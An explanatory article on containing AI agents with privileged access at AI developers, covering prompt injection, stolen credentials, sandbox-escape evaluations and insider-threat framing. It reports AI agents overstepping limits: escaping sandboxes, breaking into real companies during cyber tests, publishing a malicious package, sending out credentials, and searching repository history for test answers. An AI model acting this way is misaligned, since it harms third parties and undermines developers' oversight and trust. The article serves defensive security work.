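# Security engineering for AI agents with privileged access inside AI developers: threat models and containment

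## What AI agents do inside the companies that build them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents to the public and also use agents on their own systems to write and review code, launch experiments, monitor training runs and track down faults. Much of this work requires privileged access, meaning permission to read, change or run things that ordinary users cannot, such as training code, computing clusters, passwords and keys. Security engineering for these agents means deciding what each one is allowed to access and limiting the damage if one goes wrong or someone else takes control of it.

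Companies have long had to trust a few human administrators with permissions of this kind, but they have only recently, and quickly, extended that trust to agents. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026, they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

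### The systems of an AI developer

A developer of large models does most of its research on clusters, which are big groups of specialized processors. A program called a scheduler assigns these machines to the jobs people submit. A training job adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and saves copies along the way. An evaluation job tests the skills and safety of a finished or partly trained model. In much current training, the model attempts tasks inside containers, which are small, temporary software environments, and the job rewards successful attempts. A training cluster therefore spends part of its time running commands that a model wrote, even before anyone has assigned an agent any work.

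Everything else depends on a few services around the clusters. The code repository holds the source code, including the code for training and monitoring models. The package store keeps copies of the software libraries that jobs install. Nearly every machine fetches from it, which makes it a shared service, meaning an internal system that many otherwise isolated environments can reach. A secrets manager holds passwords and keys and gives them to programs that can prove their identity. The storage for finished weights needs particular care, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Investigators later use the logs to work out who did what.

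*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI governance institute GovAI, lists what agents may have access to: model weights, production codebases, safety evaluation pipelines and the ability to launch training runs. Access to the evaluation pipelines is perhaps the most awkward of these, because an agent that can edit them can alter the tests the company uses to judge its next model.

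### How an agent acts on those systems

The model runs on inference hardware, machines that take in text and return more text. An ordinary program, usually called the harness, sends the model its task and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a command, such as one to list failed jobs, the harness runs it somewhere else, perhaps in a container on the cluster or on an engineer's laptop. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the task is finished. Some tools start further agents, called subagents, each of which runs its own loop.

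The model's text has no effect until the harness acts on it. The possible effects then depend on where the commands run and which credentials are available there. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and carries that identity's permissions. The cluster checks the token, which is the same whether a person or a model typed the command. An agent that uses an engineer's login can therefore do whatever the engineer can, and the logs will show the engineer's name.

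Credentials also outlast the session that used them. Charnock and colleagues note that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Shutting down an agent's loop therefore does not revoke a key that has already leaked.

### An example: repairing a training job

After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs started to fail. While they were still failing, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it what Anthropic describes as "little more than some text content and cluster access". Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the single debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

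"Cluster access" can mean almost any set of permissions, and most containment terms describe what those permissions should be. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to repair one failing job could issue it a token that lets it read that job's logs and restart that job on a test machine. This follows least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. An engineer in a hurry could instead lend the agent a personal login that can restart any team's jobs, open the weight storage and fetch keys from the secrets manager. The repair goes equally well either way, and is probably faster with the login because the agent never has to stop and ask for anything.

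The two arrangements differ in their blast radius, which is everything that could be harmed if one account or component were compromised. The blast radius is a single job with the narrow token, but a large part of the company's research with the borrowed login.

The engineer can also run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. To test a fix, for example, the agent may need to install a library, which requires a connection to the package store. Traffic that leaves an environment is called egress, and any route permitted for the agent's work can also carry data out. A sandbox that can connect only to the package store is much more restrictive than one that can connect to the open internet.

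The agent might also find credentials as it works. If the failing job's configuration file contains a token for a storage system, whoever controls the agent can use the token to reach that system, and from there whatever it connects to. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and it is why the blast radius of an account is often larger than you would expect from its list of permissions.

Least privilege is hard to apply to debugging because nobody yet knows where the fault is. An access token limited to one job would have been useless in the Anthropic incident, where the agent had to compare many running jobs to find what they had in common. An engineer who grants too little access has to keep granting more, and will be tempted to grant too much the next time.

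### Access that someone granted and access that an agent acquired

In the repair example, the token and the login both came from the engineer. This is granted access, meaning that somebody decided to give it, however carelessly. Acquired access is what an agent gets by breaking something, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to confine it.

Access that a company grants an agent and access the agent acquires on its own need different defenses. A security team can list the access it has granted and revoke some of it, but that list won't include what the agent has acquired. How much an agent can acquire depends on how well the barriers hold, how good the agent is at finding flaws, and how soon somebody notices.

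Charnock and colleagues collect incidents from 2026. In one clear case, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July through a vulnerable package proxy, the gateway to a package store. Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on machines that mistakenly had live internet access, and models that should have been isolated compromised the production systems of three organizations. One of Meta's models also reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems.

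Nobody at Anthropic or Meta had decided to give those models internet access, but the models could get online without bypassing any controls. They breached the other organizations' systems only afterwards. For a defender, the open connection counts as granted access, because the company's own configuration allowed it and an inspection of that configuration could have revealed it. A list of the permissions that staff *meant* to give would not have included it.

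Computing power is worth monitoring under both headings. An agent with unauthorized compute could keep itself running, or run more copies, without anyone knowing. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute use.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is an early and detailed account of the practice from Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. The report defines the term more narrowly, to cover only systems that stay within the developing organization, and characterizes internal deployment by three features.

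Internal agents may have weaker safeguards. A developer can start using a model internally before or during its safety training. Some research inside companies uses helpful-only models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so developers withhold them from the public. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability, and developers have less commercial reason to accept that when the users are colleagues. Stix and colleagues describe this part of their account as speculative because outsiders could see so little. Charnock and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still say only that internal agents "may" operate with fewer guardrails.

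The next feature Stix and colleagues list is privileged access, a term they use in their own sense to mean permission to *use the model* before its release. The whole company might have this access, or a few teams, or only the leadership, and other AI systems might have it too. These users may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee who could change it freely could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest.

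In security engineering, "privileged access" refers instead to what an account can reach, which is the sense that matters for containing an agent. Stix and colleagues discuss it under "affordances", the resources and opportunities through which an AI system can affect the world. They loosely sort these into permissions to read, write and execute. The extreme case they consider is a system that holds all three permissions over its own weights and oversight mechanisms, or over those of its successor.

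The remaining feature, privileged application, is how people use the model once they have it. Uses range from an employee asking it questions, to the model taking over part of someone's work, to the model acting as a virtual worker that carries out a whole project and makes its own decisions. When the report came out in April 2025, this last use was mostly a forecast.

### Why developers grant the access

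By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, total agent running time had been below the human total. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they get done. The median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices.

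Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

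The kind of work an agent does matters more for security than the amount. An agent that only writes code can hand its patch to a person and needs no access to live systems, but some of the work agents do best requires that access. OpenAI found marked growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, and its staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

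Newer OpenAI figures fit this pattern. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. To check a training run, an agent must connect to the cluster and its logs. The pressure to grant agents access therefore comes from work they are already useful for, which is close to the training infrastructure.

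AI companies have a commercial motive to automate AI research, because researchers are their scarcest and most expensive labor. Stix and colleagues expect that whichever company automates that labor first will pull further ahead. They treat each grant of access as a strategic decision, because an agent with more resources and fewer restrictions can do harder tasks but is harder for its developer to oversee. OpenAI also argues that an automated researcher could improve safety by working on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on defenses against dangerous agents. It aims to have such a researcher by March 2028, but concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself.

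People still direct this work, but they follow its details less closely than before. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the six months before its September account involved at least one human intervention. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might come to write code faster than engineers could comfortably review it. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and the company describes human code review as a bottleneck. In response, it has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

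## What it means for an agent to be compromised

An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve the people who authorized it, whether an attacker tricked it or it went wrong without one. Incident responders usually see the action first, such as a key in use at an odd hour or a job nobody remembers submitting, and may not learn the cause for weeks.

The cause still matters, because it determines what an adversary knows and can try again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. For agents inside a developer, four causes are worth separating:

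- An outsider steers the agent through text it reads.
- Someone steals or misuses the agent's credentials.
- The agent oversteps in order to finish its task.
- The model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's term "model misbehavior" includes both overstepping and unintended aims. An agent that oversteps to complete its task has no reason to keep overstepping once the task is done, but a model with aims of its own might continue.

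### Text that an outsider plants

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text in material an agent reads in order to steer what the agent does. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company. The text can be in a comment in a public code repository or a page of library documentation, as long as an agent eventually reads it. An outside attacker probably knows little about the company's internal systems but can practice on similar public models. If the injection works, the attacker can use anything the agent's credentials give access to.

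Attackers can easily repeat an injection attempt, and repetition makes success more likely. On a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can leave text in many places. Some injections also persist without further effort from the attacker. If planted text gets into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, the agent rereads it every time it starts.

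In one published example, outsiders reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's egress filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work, but didn't check whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

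### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

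The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler acting as a deputy for both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with authority from each. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for which file, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request.

The obvious fixes did not work well. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually required fourteen logical operators.

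Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who could not write to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

Prompt injection is the same failure, but with a deputy that is far easier to misdirect. The agent holds the company's credentials and reads text from people who have no authority. If it follows an instruction in that text, the company's credentials make the action succeed. The Cowork case fits Hardy's account closely, because the agent combined the user's permission to read the folder with the attacker's key for the upload.

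The parallel is limited because Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, in a place the programmer had made for one. An agent receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, and any sentence in it might work as an instruction. Capabilities therefore can't stop an agent from being misled, though they can reduce what a misled agent can do. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after the Cowork report. It now suggests thinking of an egress allowlist as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a domain is permission to use every function available there.

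### Stolen and misused credentials

Someone who steals an agent's credential gets the agent's permissions and may no longer need the agent. An injection can fail on a given attempt, but a stolen key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. An employee who abuses a legitimate login has the same advantage and also knows where the valuable systems are.

An agent can also give an attacker more access than a stolen account would alone. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide assistant that runs on its own broad credentials and takes requests from any developer. An attacker who controls one ordinary user's account can ask the assistant for source code that the user could not have opened directly. This is another confused deputy, but the request appears to come from a legitimate user.

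The closest published example from inside an AI developer is a February 2026 test in which an Anthropic researcher phished a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One of the prompt's setup steps was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model defenses check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

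One cause of compromise can easily lead to another. The exercise began as a prompt injection, but a real attack would have given the attacker working keys. When Anthropic's staff later discussed the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Overstepping to finish a task

Sometimes an agent oversteps without an adversary. It knows its task and whatever it has read along the way, and it can reach anything its permissions cover or it has the skill to break into. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test and escape a sandbox to complete a task. It finds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at discovering workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

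The most serious examples come from the cybersecurity tests in which models that had mistakenly been given internet access broke into real organizations. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of these incidents, including a fourth that it had since discovered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

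Claude Mythos 5 went further and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. To the vendor, this was credential theft committed by the agent.

Anthropic attributes these actions to recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. An engineer in the middle of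 an incident has much less evidence than Anthropic, which took more than a month to revise its account of the cause even though it had the full transcripts and could examine the models' internals.

Copies of a model often respond similarly to the same situation, so overstepping can recur without anyone planning it. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, but Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of the exercise, which no network control enforced.

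These were cybersecurity exercises with safeguards disabled, and overstepping is much rarer in ordinary use. In its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reports such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean dozens of cases per million.

### Aims the developer did not intend

A model with unintended aims would itself be the adversary. It would have the agent's permissions from the start and might have learned how the monitoring works from the company's code and documents. Every copy would run on the same weights and might share those aims, so stopping one copy would not be enough. The model could also work normally for employees until one of them gave it access worth abusing.

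Anthropic's published investigations contain no clear example of this. The Mythos 5 incident comes closest. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that transcript with stronger evidence that the targets were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic still classifies the case as reckless pursuit of an assigned task, which seems right, since everything the model did was directed at the exercise. Recklessness is also unintended, so the distinction here depends on whether the agent is working toward its task or toward something else.

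Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives misalignment its own threat model. It distinguishes known problems, unknown problems that depend on context, and unknown problems that pervade a model's behavior. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It judges that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent problems, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for pervasive ones. The argument about severe pervasive misalignment therefore relies heavily on it not arising.

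### What a compromised agent can damage

Developers use their most powerful models internally for months before release, which makes those models attractive to thieves and saboteurs, including states. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the industry's security is probably insufficient against such attackers. It also describes how future models might themselves cause harm by running unauthorized copies of themselves on company servers, leaking their own source code or corrupting the development of later models.

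Stolen weights are probably the hardest loss to reverse, because a company cannot recall a copy. A rogue deployment, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible, takes computing power and lets whoever controls it keep working. Sabotage of a later model could outlast the agent that carried it out. Leaked secrets include research, customer data and keys. Third parties can be harmed even if they never agreed to give an agent access to their systems.

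The table combines these assets with the four causes. Entries marked "Reported" happened in a published incident, disclosure or test, and the other entries are possibilities.

| At stake | Planted text | Stolen or misused credential | Overstepping | Unintended aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Agent sends a copy out by a permitted route | Thief downloads them from storage | Agent copies them somewhere convenient but poorly protected | Model copies itself out |
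| Control of computing power (rogue deployment) | Agent launches jobs for an attacker | Thief runs agents on the cluster | Agent leaves subagents running after its task | Model starts hidden copies of itself |
| Later models | Agent alters training data or code | Saboteur edits training code | Agent weakens a test so that its own job passes | Model shapes its successor |
| Secrets | Reported: Cowork uploads; credentials sent out in the phishing exercise | Thief uses one key to find others | Reported: an earlier Claude model searched for user credentials | Model collects keys for later |
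| Third parties | Agent sends customers' data to an attacker | Thief enters customers' systems | Reported: break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Model attacks outsiders for its own ends |

### An agent that finds a key

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing job. The agent finds a storage token in a configuration file, uses it to fetch missing data, and fixes the job. The agent is not obviously compromised, since it did what the engineer wanted.

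However, the engineer is only one of the people who authorized the agent. The company decided which systems it could use, and somebody issued the token for a purpose. If that purpose was to let this job load its data, the agent can reasonably use the token to test the job. If the token belongs to a colleague and gives access to the whole storage system, the agent has used authority that nobody gave it. By the definition above, it is compromised, even though the repair worked and no harm followed.

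The security team has the same work to do whether or not the agent's repair was helpful. It has to revoke the token, check what the agent opened and find out why the token was in a readable file. The company shares the blame because its configuration exposed the token, but that exposure did not authorize the agent to use it. "The task seemed to require it" is not a sufficient excuse either, because it would also excuse much of what Mythos 5 did.

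The definition gives no sharp answer when nobody recorded what a token was for. The agent should then stop and ask.

### How often models take what is outside the sandbox

Anthropic tests for roughly this behavior. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presents an evaluation that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the evaluation has 26 environments and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The bait may be a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Some prompts add pressure, such as a deadline, but none permits the model to leave the sandbox.

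According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic grades the results at three levels: the model reaches outside or tries to, it uses what it finds there, and it does so without any reasonable authorization. The hard case of the found token depends on whether the model had that authorization. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

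A separate evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, measured how often models used material from outside the sandbox. Faisal reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These are not directly comparable with Siren's rates for reaching outside the sandbox or for misuse.

Mythos 5.2 shows less sandbox-breaking behavior even though it is better at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who found that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for vulnerabilities. The improvement in behavior is therefore more likely due to a change in what the model tends to do than to a loss of skill. Anthropic thinks training on boundaries may have contributed but has not fully established the cause.

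None of these rates predicts how often agents will overstep at work. Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, and Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its products. Both would make the rates too high. Awareness of being tested could make them too low. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's general behavioral audit, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals connected such awareness to a choice the model made. Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior.

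How often models reach outside the sandbox also depends on the prompt. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Engineers routinely write instructions like these, usually without considering sandboxes.

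### Safeguards that depend on the cause

Training and clear instructions work best against overstepping. In Siren, a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules made models 68 to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Such rules don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key directly, and a model with aims of its own might ignore them.

Vetting a model before release has a similar weakness, because it finds only the problems that the tests provoke. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents later showed. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope.

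After an agent has overstepped, its developer can re-run the situation to estimate how often the agent would do so again. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Re-runs can also show that an incident could easily have been worse. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most re-runs it continued.

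The same method is much less informative about an outsider, who can change the planted text after each failure. The method gives no information about what a thief will do with a stolen key. A model with hidden aims might also recognize the re-run as a test.

Limits on what an agent can reach work without anyone knowing whether a problem comes from a user, the model or an attacker. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. Anthropic thinks only limits of this kind would have worked in the phishing exercise, namely a block on the outgoing request and a boundary that kept the credentials file away from the agent.

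Researchers with very different threat models recommend such limits. Goel assumes that agents are benign but fallible. In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent will eventually turn malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks on any defense. Their system lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, and it can forbid outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file. Both rules apply regardless of why the agent wants to send data.

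Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, with ten runs per scenario. Without defenses, the agent followed planted instructions in 90% of runs. In two other scenarios, which exposed secrets through the agent's environment or through a script it ran, every run was unsafe. Light measures, such as removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the failures. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the percentages are not estimates of how common the failures are.

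How well limits on an agent's reach work still depends on the adversary's skill. Lu and colleagues must assume that their isolation software has no flaws, and they concede that no such software exists in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the flaw that let OpenAI's models out in July 2026 was previously unknown. A sandbox that contains a careless agent may therefore fail against one trying hard to escape, and the security team often won't know in advance which kind it has.

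## Whether to treat an agent as an outsider or an insider

Companies use different methods to protect their systems from customers and from their own staff. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Buck Shlegeris calls these security from outsiders and security from insiders. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they work against their developers. The security staff he talked to at AI companies often seemed to think of agents mostly as outsiders, but he thinks the agents' work will make them insiders.

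A customer of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can run any code on a rented machine but shouldn't be able to open another customer's private storage. Nothing a Facebook user types into a new post should reveal a stranger's messages. Software enforces these limits without anyone having to notice or react, because there are far too many users for staff to watch. Shlegeris sometimes calls a system "manifestly safe" if it aims to stay safe whatever its users enter.

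The engineers who run AWS or Facebook are harder to confine with rules. Some can directly access machines that hold user data, and they could hide harmful behavior in the code they write. Companies therefore rely on other people to check them. Several engineers have to approve a sensitive command, and a colleague has to review new code before it runs with access to private data. Engineers who try to break these controls risk losing their jobs or being arrested, so they can't keep trying attacks the way a remote hacker can.

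In practice every company mixes the two approaches. Security staff investigate odd activity in case a hacker has got past the automatic limits, and engineers often work through internal tools that offer only known, safe actions.

### Why agents might combine the hard parts of both

Shlegeris's argument about agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful agents need broad, fine-grained access, as engineers do.
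2. Fixed rules alone can't protect systems from anyone with that much access, because there are too many ways to misuse it.
3. Agents are numerous, as customers are, so they outnumber the people guarding against them.
4. Agents therefore combine the hard part of insider security with the hard part of outsider security.

He offers the claim about access as a guess. The repair at Anthropic supports it, because the agent had to compare many jobs. But an agent can read the logs of a thousand jobs without permission to restart any of them, so a lot of this work might need broad access only for reading.

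The comparison with customers overstates how far agents outnumber staff. OpenAI's research organization was running about three agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, far below the ratio of AWS customers to AWS staff. The number of actions may matter more. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* predicts that a misaligned model will take many more actions than a human spy, and could hide a few catastrophic ones among them.

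Shlegeris later described two possible levels of access for agents in *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (Redwood Research, July 2025). With narrower access, agents have roughly the permissions of a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to a scheduler, and the infrastructure isolates those jobs from everything else. With broader access, agents also rewrite the scheduler, operating system and network software that enforce such limits. Shlegeris was unsure how strongly companies would be pushed toward broader access.

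He thinks even the narrower possibility is dangerous. An agent whose job is to generate training data could poison that data without breaking any rule that AWS enforces on its customers. An agent that already has access to a powerful model's weights could start unauthorized copies of the model. In both cases, the harmful action uses the same permission as the assigned one, so the difficulty does not come from the breadth of the access. Only someone who examines the work can tell the two actions apart.

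A company can decide separately for each asset whether to treat an agent as an outsider or an insider. For example, it can treat an agent as an outsider to the storage for finished weights, with a fixed rule that no agent's account may open it, and as an insider to the training data, where somebody has to check what the agent produces.

Shlegeris also expects pressure to give up existing barriers. Researchers now waste some computing power to save their own time, for example by rebuilding containers to avoid software conflicts. If agents' labor becomes cheap relative to processors, a company might save computing power by having many agents share one server, or even one user account, and coordinate among themselves. It would then be much harder to trace how information passed between agents.

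### What practitioners replied

In a reply to Shlegeris's 2025 post, a former systems administrator suggested what security teams may have in mind when they picture agents as outsiders. The model runs on specialized inference hardware, and its commands can run on different machines. Running on that hardware doesn't give the model any privileges on it. A company can therefore draw a hard boundary between the inference hardware and the tools, and investigate any sign that an agent has affected the hardware as if an outside user had broken in.

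This advice is sound and helps protect the weights, which have to be loaded on the inference hardware, but it doesn't protect the training code, data and keys on the other side of the boundary. The boundary also weakens if agents work on the inference software itself, and OpenAI already tests them on that kind of work.

Another commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of agents from no more than 20% of the access. Agents could report when more access would help, and a person could decide whether the request was reasonable. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to test these figures. Even if the figures are right on average, the remaining benefit may include the urgent debugging that companies value most.

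A skeptical reader of Shlegeris's post thought companies would grant broad access whatever the security team preferred. Wherever an agent lacks an employee's privileges, a human has to step in and becomes a bottleneck. An agent that does a whole task would probably also work better than several agents with separate permissions, and be cheaper and easier to build. The reader would have liked companies to build small, locked-down systems for agents but didn't expect them to.

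One reply was that human developers could also ship features faster if they all had full control of the live servers and the database, yet most software companies don't allow it. That is a fair point, since it shows that companies don't always choose convenience. But ordinary software companies had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI developers have handed over much of their coding to AI in under two years and are competing to go faster. The permissions companies actually grant would be better evidence, and outside assessors have since reported these for four developers.

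A third suggestion was that agents should request permission for each task, down to specific rows or fields in a database. Companies give staff standing permissions partly to keep them content, since a person who had to make a thousand such requests in a row would quit. An agent wouldn't mind, and the requests would hardly slow it down. Shlegeris agrees that agents may be able to work under fine-grained permissions with little difficulty.

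Google DeepMind's head of security, Four Flynn, reached a similar position from the opposite starting point. He explains in an interview for *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) why permissions based on an employee's role break down for agents. One agent may do work that belongs to several roles, and in an automated process it can be unclear whom the agent is working for. Flynn imagines an agent that is allowed to open a database for one task but, minutes later, is not allowed to open it for another.

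An agent can easily make requests, but somebody has to decide whether to approve them. If people decide, they face the problem of numbers that Shlegeris started with, and a tired engineer will approve almost any request. If software decides, someone has to specify in advance what each kind of task needs, which is feasible for routine work but difficult for debugging. A company could also let another agent decide, but then it has to trust that agent's judgment.

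One commenter, hmartyb, replied that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and not an employee with intentions. The commenter added that IT departments have always had to trust human administrators, and that a properly aligned AI would be easier to control than a person because it won't plug in a USB stick it found in the parking lot. Another commenter objected that this holds only if the agent is limited to an approved list of actions. Otherwise, the second commenter said, a model told not to delete security checks will delete them anyway.

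hmartyb is right that a company remains responsible for what its software does, and that an approved list is one way to control it. But a script runs the commands its author wrote, while an agent chooses its commands as it goes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during an exercise without anyone having written an instruction to do so. The comparison with scripts works best for an arrangement that a different commenter described, in which an employee gives a task to a coding agent, reads the result and submits it under the usual review. That was a reasonable description of many companies in 2025. It fits less well now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code and human review can't keep up.

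### Insiders without bad intentions

Insider risk doesn't depend on intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, points out that the US government's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition requires only authorized access and an action that causes damage. An AI model can meet both conditions, and the memo concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose.

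The memo covers models that government agencies and contractors use, some on classified networks. Most rules there were written for "a person", so programs that vet and monitor cleared staff may not cover a model with the same access. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test each model in the setting where it will work for misuse of its access, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring fail. They also want agencies to define in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access.

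They make a good case that a model can do the same kinds of damage as a person. Their evidence that models would do so comes mostly from artificial tests, as they acknowledge. It also doesn't follow that the remedies used for people will work for models.

Google DeepMind treats its own agents as insiders. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. But when their team reviewed a million coding tasks, most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, so an insider program for agents will mostly deal with mistakes.

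Microsoft's chief executive took the same view in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies should treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". He wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised and to ensure that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task.

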